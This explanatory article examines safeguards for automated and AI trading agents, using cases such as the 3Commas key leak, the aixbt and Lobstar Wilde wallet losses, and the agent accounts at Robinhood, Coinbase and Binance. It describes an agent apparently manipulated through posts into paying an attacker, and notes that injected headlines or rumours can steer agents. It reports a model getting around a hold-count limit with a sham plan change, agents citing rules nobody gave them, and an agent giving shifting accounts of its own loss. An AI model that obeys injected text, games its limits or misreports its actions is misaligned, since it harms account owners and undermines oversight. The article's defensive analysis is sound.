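Expiry dates, which are most useful for keys an owner has forgotten, would have helped less. About 78% of the stolen keys dated from 2022, though a few went back to 2019 and 2020. In December, 3Commas advised customers to replace their keys about every 90 days, a practice that would have made the oldest stolen keys useless. But customers would have given the new keys to the same service, and a thief who still had access could have copied those too.

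A delay before large withdrawals might have changed the outcome in 2019, when the alarms went off moments too late. The delay only helps if a person or another automatic check examines the withdrawal before it goes through. Delays can also help victims of forced trades if they apply to the thief's account. 3Commas told customers that the sooner they went to the police, the sooner exchanges could freeze the money, but many people who leave a bot running don't check their account every day.

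On 16 November 2022, 3Commas introduced a separate, more heavily protected system for storing keys. The new system could not stop thieves from using keys they had already copied, so the company needed to have its customers' keys replaced at the same time.

Secure key storage also can't stop a thief who gets into a customer's account at the bot service. Less than a year after the leak, 3Commas disclosed another breach, in which customers saw unauthorised trades soon after somebody had reset their passwords. Blockworks reports that, according to the company, no API secrets had leaked and most affected customers had not turned on two-factor authentication. The thieves didn't need the secrets, because 3Commas would use them on behalf of anyone logged in to the account. An IP allowlist wouldn't have helped either, since the orders would have come from 3Commas.

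### India's rules for consumer bots

India has made several of these defences compulsory for customers of its stockbrokers. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), set them out in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), and the exchanges specified the details.

A broker may accept a program's orders only if they carry a customer-specific key and come from a fixed internet address the broker has approved. Customers must log in with two-factor authentication through OAuth, which lets them authorise an outside program without giving it their password. The broker must handle all complaints about the bots it admits, and companies that supply bots are legally the broker's agents. A victim would at least know where to complain, whereas 3Commas and Binance could each send CoinMamba away.

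The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) requires people who write their own bots to register them only if the bots exceed 10 orders a second, counted separately for each exchange and market segment, according to Zerodha's *A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025). Zerodha, a large Indian broker, planned to reject any orders above that rate, according to a post on its developer forum, Kite Connect.

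Ten orders a second is 600 a minute, so the threshold would catch a runaway program like Knight Capital's, which averaged about 1,500 trades a second, but not the faulty bot described earlier, which lost $20 a minute with 20 round trips. It would also miss a thief, who may need only a few orders. The regulator uses the threshold mainly to decide which programs need closer supervision.

Every automated order must also carry an identifier from the exchange, and exchanges must be able to use a kill switch on orders from a single algorithm, so they can stop a faulty bot rented by thousands of people without halting anyone else's orders. But unregistered bots below the threshold use standard tags, according to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). The tag alone doesn't identify one customer's home-made bot, so the broker would presumably have to block that customer's key to stop it.

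The rules are strictest for bots that customers rent. If customers can't see how a bot makes its decisions, its supplier must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on the strategy, and register the bot again whenever the logic changes. NSE also requires rented bots to run on the broker's servers. An outside company that stores a million customers' keys and sends their orders from its own computers, as 3Commas did, would not comply. The hosting requirement removes one target for attackers but makes the security of the broker's servers more important. NSE bans market orders from algorithms, so bots must use limit orders.

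The rules were due to start in August 2025, but brokers and bot suppliers asked for more time. The regulator moved the date to October, then gave unprepared brokers a series of deadlines (SEBI, 2025). Brokers that missed them could not accept new customers for automated trading from 5 January 2026, and the full rules have applied to every broker since 1 April.

The broker FYERS now rejects orders from any IP address that a customer hasn't registered, and it requires a new two-factor login every trading day, according to its *What are the new SEBI rules for retail algo trading*. A stolen login session therefore stops working within about a day. However, owners can no longer leave a bot alone for a week, which was why many of them had one. The address check covers only orders, so a thief with a working session might still be able to read the account from an unregistered address.

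On 20 November 2026 NSE tightened the rules again. Brokers and bot suppliers may now give fixed-address access only to customers who write their own algorithms, not to those using a supplier's ready-made ones, according to Akila News' *શેરબજારમાં અલ્ગો ટ્રેડિંગના નિયમો બદલાયા* (2026), a report in Gujarati. NSE's guidance already required rented bots to run on brokers' servers, so the new circular suggests that some suppliers had been avoiding that requirement by treating their customers as programmers. None of these rules covers crypto exchanges, where the thefts from 3Commas' customers took place.

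## 2025 to early 2026: AI agents with their own trading funds

A thief needs a key or password to take money through an ordinary trading bot, but an AI agent that reads public messages and controls a wallet may also send money to a stranger who asks for it. Two agents lost large sums on the social network X, in March 2025 and February 2026. People disagreed each time about what had gone wrong, but an ordinary limit on transfers would have kept both losses small.

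### aixbt and its control dashboard

aixbt is an AI agent that posts commentary on crypto markets. It also had a wallet for building model portfolios. On 18 March 2025 about 55.5 ether, worth roughly $100,000, went from that wallet to an attacker.

The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the attacker seemed to have coaxed the agent into paying through a series of posts. The agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, instead blamed a "dashboard access hack", saying that someone broke into the dashboard that controls the agent and queued two malicious replies, which led to the payment.

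The agent's own posts supported the first explanation. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes one in which the agent wrote that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon". But the agent also gave the amount as 30 ether, and after the maintainer's statement it stopped mentioning bait and promised better security. These posts are poor evidence, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its actions without consulting a log. The maintainer presumably had the logs, but also had a reason to prefer an explanation in which nobody had fooled the product.

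The two explanations call for different remedies. If posts persuaded the agent, anyone with an X account could try the same thing as often as they liked, and new passwords wouldn't stop them. If this was a conventional break-in through the dashboard, the team responded sensibly by pausing the dashboard, changing servers and replacing its keys.

Even in the maintainer's version, two queued replies were enough to move $100,000. Whichever version is true, a list of allowed recipients would have blocked the payment. The list could be short, since a wallet used for trading only has to pay a few trading programs and its owner. It would have to be stored where the dashboard couldn't change it, or the intruder could have added an address first.

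### Lobstar Wilde and the forgotten tokens

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding about $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL. The agent ran on OpenClaw and had its own X account. According to HodlFM, Pash announced that he had told it to "make no mistakes". He said its goal was to trade its way to $1 million.

Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and gave the agent about 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money. On 22 February a user asked for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent 52.4 million tokens, its entire holding.

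Pash, who writes as pashpashpash, explained the accident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, it normally prompts the agent to save important facts to a file, but a crash skips that step. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations to catch up.

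The agent recovered its habit of giving tokens away, but not the information that it already owned 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth for the new beggar, checked its balance only afterward, and mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought.

An X user called Branch had instead suggested a decimal error, in which the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and sent a thousand times as many. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) also describes the accident this way. The values roughly match, since 52,439 tokens were worth between $250 and $440 at the prices reported that day. But the agent sent the wallet's exact balance, which a decimal error would have matched only by chance. Pash's explanation is more convincing because it doesn't need that coincidence and Pash could read the agent's transcripts.

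A simple check of the transfer amount would have caught the mistake under either explanation. Four SOL should have bought roughly 50,000 tokens, and the agent was about to send a thousand times that many.

### What 52 million tokens were worth

HodlFM valued the transfer at about $441,788, while Sikder and the agent put it at about $250,000. Both figures are the number of tokens multiplied by a market price, which was changing quickly. HodlFM reports that the price later nearly tripled, from $0.0038 to about $0.011.

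The recipient sold everything about 15 minutes after receiving it, for only about $40,000. (The same wallet had reportedly held about $50,000 beforehand, which is a separate sum.) Small tokens commonly trade against a pool of tokens and money held by a program on the blockchain. Under the usual pricing rule, and ignoring fees, a seller receives:

**proceeds = money in pool × tokens sold ÷ (tokens in pool + tokens sold)**

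Suppose a pool holds $50,000 and 6 million tokens, which makes the price about $0.0083. At that price 52.4 million tokens are worth about $437,000 on paper, but selling them all to the pool brings in about $45,000. No seller can take out more than the $50,000 in the pool, however many tokens they have.

Pash's loss is harder to determine. The tokens had been a gift, and the agent earned a fee on each trade. The publicity brought in so much trading that the agent's wallet soon held more than $300,000, a recovery few owners can expect after an accident.

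A limit of $500 per transfer would have allowed the intended gift and blocked the actual one. Because that limit depends on a price that can triple, a second limit of, say, 1% of the holding would also be useful. A list of allowed recipients wouldn't have suited an agent that often gave money to strangers. A delay on large transfers would have worked if it came with an alert, since Pash learned of the mistake only when people began tagging him.

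### An agent that could trade but not pay

An ordinary blockchain wallet can't enforce any of these limits. Four days after Lobstar Wilde's accident, the research company DXRG opened a trading event that avoided the problem. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

Customers put ether into 3,505 vaults, blockchain programs that hold money under fixed rules. An AI agent traded the money in each vault for 21 days. It could exchange ether for any of 12 approved tokens and back, but it couldn't withdraw funds, change its settings or call other programs. Software outside the model rejected trades that exceeded the owner's size limit or were at too bad a price. An agent that got its balance wrong, as Lobstar Wilde did, might have made a bad trade, but it couldn't have given the tokens to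 a stranger.

The vaults protected owners from theft and accidental gifts but not from poor trading. Only 16.2% finished in profit, and the median vault returned about 49% of what its owner had put in, according to the same team's later paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026).

Every exchange cost 2.3%, which punished frequent trading. If an agent exchanges its whole balance 30 times, or 15 purchases and 15 sales, and prices never move, the share left is:

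**(1 − 0.023)³⁰ ≈ 50%**

Agents usually traded only part of a balance, so this doesn't explain the median loss by itself. But each agent made a decision roughly every five minutes, and an agent with a slight bias toward trading can pay that fee many times in three weeks.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known public test of whether language models can trade profitably is Alpha Arena, run by the US startup Nof1. Its first season started on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each received $10,000 in real money to trade perpetual futures in six cryptocurrencies on Hyperliquid.

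Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the experiment's design. Every two or three minutes, software sent each of six models recent prices, statistics calculated from them, and the state of its account. The model could bet on a rise or a fall, or hold or close a position, and it chose the size, the leverage and an exit plan. All the models had the same instructions, and they received no news and no record of their earlier decisions.

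Two sets of final results circulated. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reported percentages, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reported the balances that Nof1's founder posted.

| Model | Return (Sina) | Final balance (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | $5,799 |
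| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | $4,126 |

The lists differ by more than $1,000 for three of the models, perhaps because they were compiled at different times. The same models finish first and last on both lists, and on either list the group lost between 28% and 30% of its money.

News reports presented the result as a national contest. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* pointed out that both profitable models were Chinese and all four American ones lost. But luck alone can easily produce a gap of this size. If a trader has no skill and holds one leveraged position throughout, the typical swing in their account is roughly:

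**typical swing = leverage × typical daily price move × √days**

A position with fivefold leverage in a coin that typically moves 2% a day would typically move about 41% in either direction over 17 days. Qwen's 22% gain is well inside that range. Nof1 itself warned that early successes might be luck, and its trial runs had produced different rankings.

A short run shows more about a model's trading habits than its skill, because each model makes many decisions but ends with only one final balance. Gemini made 238 trades, while Qwen made 43. Claude rarely bet on prices falling, which Nof1 had also seen in its trial runs. In early tests, the models took small, quick profits that fees wiped out, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades.

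### Later trials

A second round, called Season 1.5, began on 20 November 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks in four contests, each with different instructions. According to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital.

The best performer was a newer version of Grok, whose predecessor had lost about half its money a few weeks earlier. It gained 34.6% in the contest where models could see their rivals' results, but 12.1% across all four contests. Qwen, which had traded patiently in the first season, made 1,418 trades in that same contest, compared with Grok's 158. The first season's ranking was of little use for predicting how an agent would behave in the second.

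Only six of the 32 results were profitable, which is stronger evidence than the first season that these models traded badly. If each result had an independent, even chance of a profit, six or fewer would be profitable about once in 3,700 tries. The true odds are less extreme because the same eight models traded the same stocks during the same two weeks.

Newer models have had mixed results. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a trial that began in April 2026, in which ten models each started with $100,000 and traded mainly currencies at live prices. After six weeks Qwen led with a gain of 9.9%, and DeepSeek, which came second in the first Alpha Arena, was last with a loss of 15.1%. Qwen had won that earlier contest too, but with a different version of the model, and if all ten models in the new trial were equally good, it would still have had a one in ten chance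 of winning.

ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle compared 11 such contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two contests. A contest with enough entrants will nearly always have a winner to advertise, as with the rankings of rented bots.

The second paper by Barton and colleagues also covers several hundred agents that customers set up between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. In the last week measured, 15% of the active agents were ahead, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The study also shows how much luck can affect results. When the researchers ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other gained $21. A customer comparing the two might well have paid more for the second.

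In another test, which didn't involve trading, the research company Andon Labs gave real money to some of the strongest models available in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five small businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, largely because it spent so little. Few new businesses make a profit in three days, so the losses reflect the time limit more than the models.

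Nof1 plans a second season with web searches and longer reasoning, but had not started it by late November 2026. In May, its founder, Jay Azhang, said that giving a model money and letting it trade alone is "not a thing yet".

### How agents fail differently from fixed-rule bots

Unlike a fixed-rule bot, an agent can pick up instructions from anything it reads, a weakness that researchers later tested with fake headlines. The instructions don't have to come from someone hostile. The person who begged Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL had no way of knowing that the agent would misread its balance.

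The wording of the owner's instructions can also have unexpected effects. In tests before the DXRG event, Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the instructions to the first. The agents then mentioned fees in 74% of their decisions, up from 3%. At one stage the agents justified 57% of their sales with rules nobody had given them, such as "Rule A". Rewording the instructions cut that share to 3% in testing, although invented claims still appeared in some trades once real money was involved.

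An agent may get around a rule even when it has clearly received it. Nof1 tried limiting a model to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. It then issued a pointless change of plan to reset the count and went back to holding. A model can't use this kind of workaround to exceed a maximum transfer size that is enforced outside it.

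A bot can also lose track of its position after a crash, for example when a confirmation goes missing. But its programmer decides what it stores and can make it query the exchange for the rest. An agent may keep an important fact only in a conversation, and nobody may notice until that conversation is gone. An agent can also keep using information that it should have discarded. One agent in DXRG's later fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks afterwards. An owner who changes an agent's instructions therefore needs to check its notes as well.

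Finally, an agent may respond differently to the same situation. Barton and colleagues replayed 280 recorded market situations three times each, giving the models no option to do nothing. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of what to trade, or in which direction, in 35% of them. Two versions of Qwen 3.7 did so in about 90% to 95%. The changes made no measurable difference to the results, and several trades can fit the same vague strategy, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

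It does make testing much less reassuring. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one decision out of 1,000. It will pass a test of 100 decisions about 90% of the time:

**0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%**

An agent that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so it would then make such an error about every three and a half days. ThinkAdvisor points out that another problem with testing on old prices is that a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 already has information about what happened that month. A fixed-rule bot doesn't have that information, though it can still be overfitted to past data.

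## May to December 2026: brokers and exchanges open accounts to AI agents

In 2026 Robinhood, Coinbase and Binance began letting AI agents trade with customers' real money. All three keep an agent's funds separate from the customer's other money, which limits what a faulty or misled agent can lose. They differ on what the agent may do with those funds, and who pays for an agent's mistakes is still unsettled.

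### Robinhood's outside and built-in agents

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May (Robinhood, 2026). A customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through MCP and puts money into a dedicated account, the only one where the agent can trade. The customer gets a notification of every trade, can follow the agent's activity in the app, and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Robinhood launched a credit card for agents on the same day.

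At first agents could trade only shares and couldn't sell short. By November they could also trade options and crypto, according to the comparison site Finder, but they couldn't transfer crypto or place options orders that combine several contracts.

The agent can still read the customer's other Robinhood accounts, including their account numbers, and Robinhood warns that its security no longer covers this information once the AI company receives it. An agent that follows a malicious instruction might therefore reveal how much money the customer has in accounts the agent cannot spend from.

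Connecting an outside agent takes some technical confidence, but on 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents that customers can set up inside its app. The customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account, picks a model from OpenAI or another AI company, and gives instructions in plain English. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week. Robinhood itself promised the agents only to eligible US customers, and gave the timing as "soon". In late October its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors on the third-quarter call that customers could use agents in the app, though the feature was at an early stage, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

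Robinhood also sells extra information sources for its agents, at $5 to $30 a month each. One $8 service tracks which stocks people are discussing on social media, so anyone who starts a rumour there could have some influence over an agent's trades.

These subscriptions are expensive for the amounts involved. Tenev said that agentic accounts held more than $250 million, and Finder gives the number of customers who had opened one as about 200,000. That makes the average balance:

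**$250 million ÷ 200,000 = $1,250**

A $10 monthly subscription costs $120 a year, or nearly 10% of that balance, and the agent would have to earn that much extra just to cover it. The average is only a rough guide, because many accounts may be empty and a few may be large.

### What "30 million a day" counts

Robinhood announced that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day. Roberts described this as agents "transacting", but the figure includes tool uses that aren't trades. Of the ten tools Robinhood listed soon after the launch, seven look up information such as balances and share prices, and only one places an order.

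By the end of September, more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, so the average was about 200 tool uses per account per day. An agent that checks one price every five minutes, day and night, uses tools 288 times a day even if it buys no shares.

The trading volume also rules out the larger reading. Finder reports that agents had traded a little over $1.6 billion since the launch. If they had made 30 million trades a day for just one month, the average trade would have been worth less than $2.

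Adoption has still been fast. Customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, according to The Information, so the number had nearly tripled by the autumn. But 200,000 is less than 1% of Robinhood's customers, and $250 million is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion they keep there.

These amounts are probably too small to move the whole market, even if many agents sell at once, but they could move a small company's share price. The arrangement does make similar decisions more likely. The built-in agents start with the same data sources and a short list of models, and Robinhood is offering one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, free until the end of the year.

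### Coinbase and Binance

Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents on 11 June. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) describes it as an account for agents that is separate from the ordinary app. The customer links an existing Coinbase account, sets spending limits and gives instructions through an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. Agents could trade crypto and derivatives from the first day, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets Users Connect AI Agents to Trading Accounts*.

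The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* (2026) reports that Coinbase's agent accounts also support x402, an open standard for payments by AI agents. The Defiant gives the example of an agent that buys paywalled data, analyses it, and trades on the result without human involvement.

An agent that can pay for data might also pay a scammer, as Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift to a stranger suggests. The spending limit is then the main protection, and its time period matters as much as its size. Suppose an owner allows $50 a day and a scammer finds a message that persuades the agent to pay the full amount every day. The owner loses $50 if they notice on the first evening, but $1,500 if they notice after 30 days.

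Binance set stricter limits on withdrawals when it launched Agent OS in August. According to Binance, an agent can trade coins directly, trade with borrowed money, and trade futures, but it can never make a withdrawal. It works in a dedicated sub-account that starts empty. According to Binance's Chinese instructions, only the customer can add money, by hand on Binance's website, and the agent can't pull any from the main account.

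The withdrawal block would have stopped a gift like Lobstar Wilde's, but it wouldn't stop somebody from tricking the agent into overpaying for an obscure coin. Thieves used such overpriced purchases when their stolen API keys couldn't withdraw funds.

### The controls compared

The table compares the three services. A dash marks a control that is unconfirmed, which doesn't mean it is missing.

| Control | Robinhood | Binance Agent OS | Coinbase for Agents |
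|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withdrawal block | Agents can't transfer crypto, and the tools listed at launch include no withdrawals | Yes, always | No, agents can make payments |
| Trade-size limit | Customer can set one | No separate cap | Customer sets spending limits |
| Loss limit | None announced beyond the deposit | None beyond the deposit | – |
| Human approval | Optional; on by default for built-in agents, still reaching customers with outside agents in November | Required or optional (sources disagree) | Not required for every trade |
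| Revocation | One-tap disconnect | Customer can move money back to the main account | – |
| Logs | Activity feed and a notification of each trade | – | – |

Human approval is the least settled of these controls. Binance's documentation says that the customer confirms every trade and transfer first. But MENA Startup Digest's *Binance Launches Agent OS for AI-Powered Crypto Trading* reports that users *can* require approval, which implies that approval is optional. Perhaps the confirmation request comes from the AI application, where users can often turn such requests off. If so, Binance wouldn't be enforcing the approval itself.

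Robinhood's early safeguard for outside agents had a similar weakness. The company said that agents would show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate", but also that an agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had told it to. The preview therefore depended on the agent following its instructions. An approval setting in Robinhood's own software is stronger because an agent can't bypass it. Finder reports that Robinhood was gradually extending this setting to outside agents. Researchers found other gaps when they tested brokers' interfaces that autumn.

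For the built-in agents, approval is on by default. That is sensible, but customers may have good reason to turn it off once Robinhood releases Loops, a feature that will let an agent repeat a task indefinitely, including trading overnight "while you sleep". With approval on, an overnight trade would have to wait until the customer woke up, when the price might have changed. Many customers who want Loops will probably turn approval off, and they will then have to rely more on a limit on the size of each trade, which Roberts reports they can set.

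The disconnect button stops the agent from trading, but it presumably leaves the agent's purchases in the account. A customer who disconnects an agent during a crash still has to decide whether to sell them.

### When the deposit is the only limit

On Binance, the amount the customer transfers to the sub-account is the only cap on what an agent can lose through trading, according to the technology site tbreak. Binance sets daily limits for its Agentic Wallet, a separate product, but not for agents that trade on the exchange. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s database of AI incidents and hazards includes Agent OS because of the missing limit (*Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade*, 2026). However, the entry was written by an AI system and doesn't represent the OECD's views.

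A deposit limit is easy to understand and doesn't need an accurate price or a willing buyer. A loss limit that works by selling the agent's holdings needs both. Such automatic sales can go badly, as they did in 2017, when some GDAX customers' ether sold for almost nothing.

But the deposit also limits how much the agent can invest. Suppose an owner wants an agent to invest $2,000 and stop if it loses $200. If they deposit $2,000, the agent can lose all of it, while depositing $200 limits the loss to about $200 but leaves the agent only that much to invest.

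Leverage makes the problem worse, since the agent can move money from the wallet for ordinary trading to the one for futures. Before fees, and until the exchange closes the position, the loss is:

**loss = stake × leverage × price move against the position**

If an agent stakes $2,000 with tenfold leverage and the price moves 5% against it, it loses $1,000, compared with $100 without leverage. A move of about 10% would use up the whole deposit, and cryptocurrencies can move that far in minutes.

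Jeff Li, a vice-president at Binance, says that the company can't see the reasoning behind an agent's orders and that responsibility stays with users, according to Finance Magnates' *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs*. No exchange that accepts orders from outside software can see that reasoning. When an agent buys a falling coin, Binance can't tell whether the owner asked for that, the agent misread a number, or someone misled it with a false headline.

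This explains why Binance doesn't try to judge individual trades, but it is a poor reason for leaving out a loss limit. An exchange can stop a losing account from trading by checking only its balance, without knowing why it is losing money. Knight Capital's automatic loss limits, for example, didn't require anyone to understand the strategies they covered.

The limit could also block new purchases without selling anything. In the example, once the account was down $200, the agent could close positions but not open them. This would avoid an automatic sale at a bad moment and stop the agent from adding to its mistakes, but the owner could still lose more on existing positions, particularly with leverage.

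Bybit, a rival exchange, shows that finer controls are practical by letting the owner of an AI sub-account limit the assets it holds and the leverage it uses. Neither is a loss limit, but capping leverage at 2x would have reduced the $1,000 loss above to $200.

### Who is responsible for an agent's mistake

The platforms hold customers responsible for their agents' trades. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that the customer assumes all risk for their orders. Binance likewise tells users they are responsible for the trades an agent places.

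There is a reasonable argument that brokers shouldn't have to pay for an agent's mistakes when the customer brings the agent. The customer chose it, wrote its instructions and decided how much money to give it. The broker filled a valid order. Someone who writes a faulty bot for their own account can't normally expect the broker to pay for the bug, and if brokers did have to pay, they would probably stop allowing outside software.

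The argument is weaker for Robinhood's built-in agents. Robinhood chooses which models to offer, connects them to its data and runs the service in its own app, yet its page advertising these agents carries the same disclaimer about third-party tools. Roberts reports that Robinhood doesn't regard hosting an agent as giving financial advice and compares an agent's suggestions and actions to a customer asking the internet or a friend. But unlike these agents, a friend usually isn't provided by the broker and doesn't place the customer's orders.

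The AI company could also be at fault. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy $200 of a stock that costs $12 a share, and it buys 200 shares for $2,400. The model may have entered the dollar amount as the number of shares, the broker may have labelled the field badly in its tool, or the customer may have typed something ambiguous. If approval was on, the customer may also have confirmed the order without reading it. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the loss in every case.

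The customer would need evidence to argue otherwise. Robinhood promises that its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. That should be straightforward for a built-in agent. With an outside agent, the conversation happens in another company's app, and Robinhood didn't explain in its announcement how its staff would see it. A dispute could then resemble CoinMamba's after the 3Commas leak, when two companies each held part of the evidence and neither paid.

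A disclaimer doesn't cancel a broker's legal duties. Under the market access rule, a broker that sends orders to an exchange has to check them whether they come from a person or a program. Those checks might stop an order for 200,000 shares, but one for 200 would look normal. India also makes brokers handle complaints about the consumer bots they admit. A similar US rule would give customers one company to complain to, but it might lead brokers to offer fewer agents.

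On 23 June a group of Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC to clarify who is responsible, sending it 13 questions. According to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), they were concerned about platforms that disclaim supervision of the agents and about many agents making the same trades at once.

The answers to several of the questions would decide cases like the one above. The lawmakers asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. That requirement covers an agent's suggestion only if the suggestion counts as the broker's recommendation rather than a third party's. The lawmakers also asked when an AI developer would have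 to register as a broker or investment adviser, and what liability it would bear for trades its agents make.

The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended funding limits, order-size limits, approval procedures, transaction logs, or a process for customer disputes. They asked whether it had assessed the risk of prompt injection and whether it needed new powers from Congress.

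The lawmakers asked for written answers by 31 July. As of early December, no SEC reply appears to be public. In the meantime, terms written by the platforms themselves are the main guide to who pays.

### FINRA's advice to brokerage firms

FINRA's published guidance on AI agents covers brokerage firms' own use of them. Its oversight report for 2026 identified agents that act without human validation as an emerging risk for its member firms, according to Finder.

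FINRA's report for 2027, published on 7 December, goes into more detail. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of member firms now say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA is concerned that agents may drift beyond their intended task, build on their own errors, and leave too little evidence for anyone to check what they did. Among other practices, it suggests that firms give agents narrow access to company systems, log their actions in detail, and make clear who has the authority to shut them down.

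It also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. The guidance is about agents that work for a brokerage firm, such as one that helps employees process documents. It doesn't advise against Robinhood's product or tell brokers to refuse orders from customers' agents, and firms don't have to follow it.

There is good reason to be stricter with a firm's agents, because they might be able to reach thousands of accounts. A customer's agent at Robinhood can trade in one account with, on average, about $1,250 in it. FINRA describes a similar danger with human employees. Criminals who steal a broker's login can get into every account the broker handles, and they use those accounts to push up the prices of small stocks.

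Still, a customer's agent can also have the weaknesses that worry FINRA, such as drifting or repeating an error, and the customer has no compliance department to read the logs. The separate account limits how much the customer can lose from such errors, but it doesn't make the errors less likely.

### Few public losses so far

As of early December, there appears to be no well-documented public case of a customer losing a large sum through one of these agent accounts. That is mildly encouraging, since a thief who had found an easy way to rob 200,000 accounts would probably have used it by now. But the services are only months old, and because the balances are small, thieves have less to steal and journalists are less likely to report losses.

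Ordinary trading losses would be even harder to see. An agent that turns $1,250 into $900 over a summer hasn't malfunctioned in any obvious way, and its owner has nobody to complain to. Robinhood's headline figures don't show how common such losses are. The $250 million is what the accounts held in October, not what customers had deposited, so it could reflect gains or losses.

The trading volume shows only that agents trade actively. The $1.6 billion traded is more than six times the October balance, and an even larger multiple of the average balance, because the accounts started from zero. Frequent trading ruined many of the agents in DXRG's vaults, where every exchange cost 2.3%. Trading costs much less at Robinhood, which charges no commission on shares, so those results don't apply directly. Robinhood could show whether the typical account makes money by publishing the median return,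 which it can calculate from its own records.

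## Autumn 2026: audits and simulations of trading agents' safeguards

Few losses from agent accounts are public, so the best evidence about their safeguards comes from documents, code and simulations. Wang and Saxena, of Texas A&M University, published two such studies in autumn 2026. They scored options-trading systems and found that more than half of those that can place orders have no pre-trade limit outside the model. They also found that a few hundred AI agents could crash a thinly traded stock in a simulated market.

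### From 765 projects to 26 systems

Wang and Saxena's October audit covers agents that trade options. Their searches of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, returned 765 projects. Filtering by keyword and then reading the remaining projects left 215 in which a language model helps choose an options trade. Most were very new, with 129 created in the two weeks around a programming contest partnered with the broker Alpaca, and 161 had no stars, GitHub's version of a like.

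The audit scored 26 systems in detail. They include all eight official broker and exchange interfaces for AI agents found in the search, two academic designs, and seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars. The other nine are smaller projects that Wang and Saxena picked for their variety, so the totals don't describe a typical agent.

The audit checked each system's public documents or code for 18 safeguards. A safeguard got full credit only if software, account settings or the broker's own rules enforced it whatever the model did. Prompt instructions, settings that are off by default and checks that the agent can pass by itself got partial credit. The broker tastytrade has a check of the last kind. An agent must do a trial run of each order and collect a code before it can submit the real one, but the same agent can use the code seconds later. This catches an agent that skips a step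 but doesn't stop one that somebody has misled.

This standard is strict but sensible, because the agent reads a rule in its prompt together with news and messages, and anyone who can write those could include text that gets the agent to ignore the rule.

### How $400 of risk becomes $9,900

The audit's main example is the pair of options whose possible loss rises from $400 to $9,900 if the trader leaves out one purchase. A put is an option to sell shares at a fixed price, and a call is an option to buy them at a fixed price. That price is called the strike, the last day to use the option is the expiry, and the buyer pays the seller a premium for the option.

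In a put spread, a trader sells one put and buys another with the same expiry and a lower strike. Here the strikes are $100 and $95, and the trader keeps $1 a share on a contract for 100 shares. If the stock falls to zero, the trader has to buy worthless shares for $100 but can sell them for $95:

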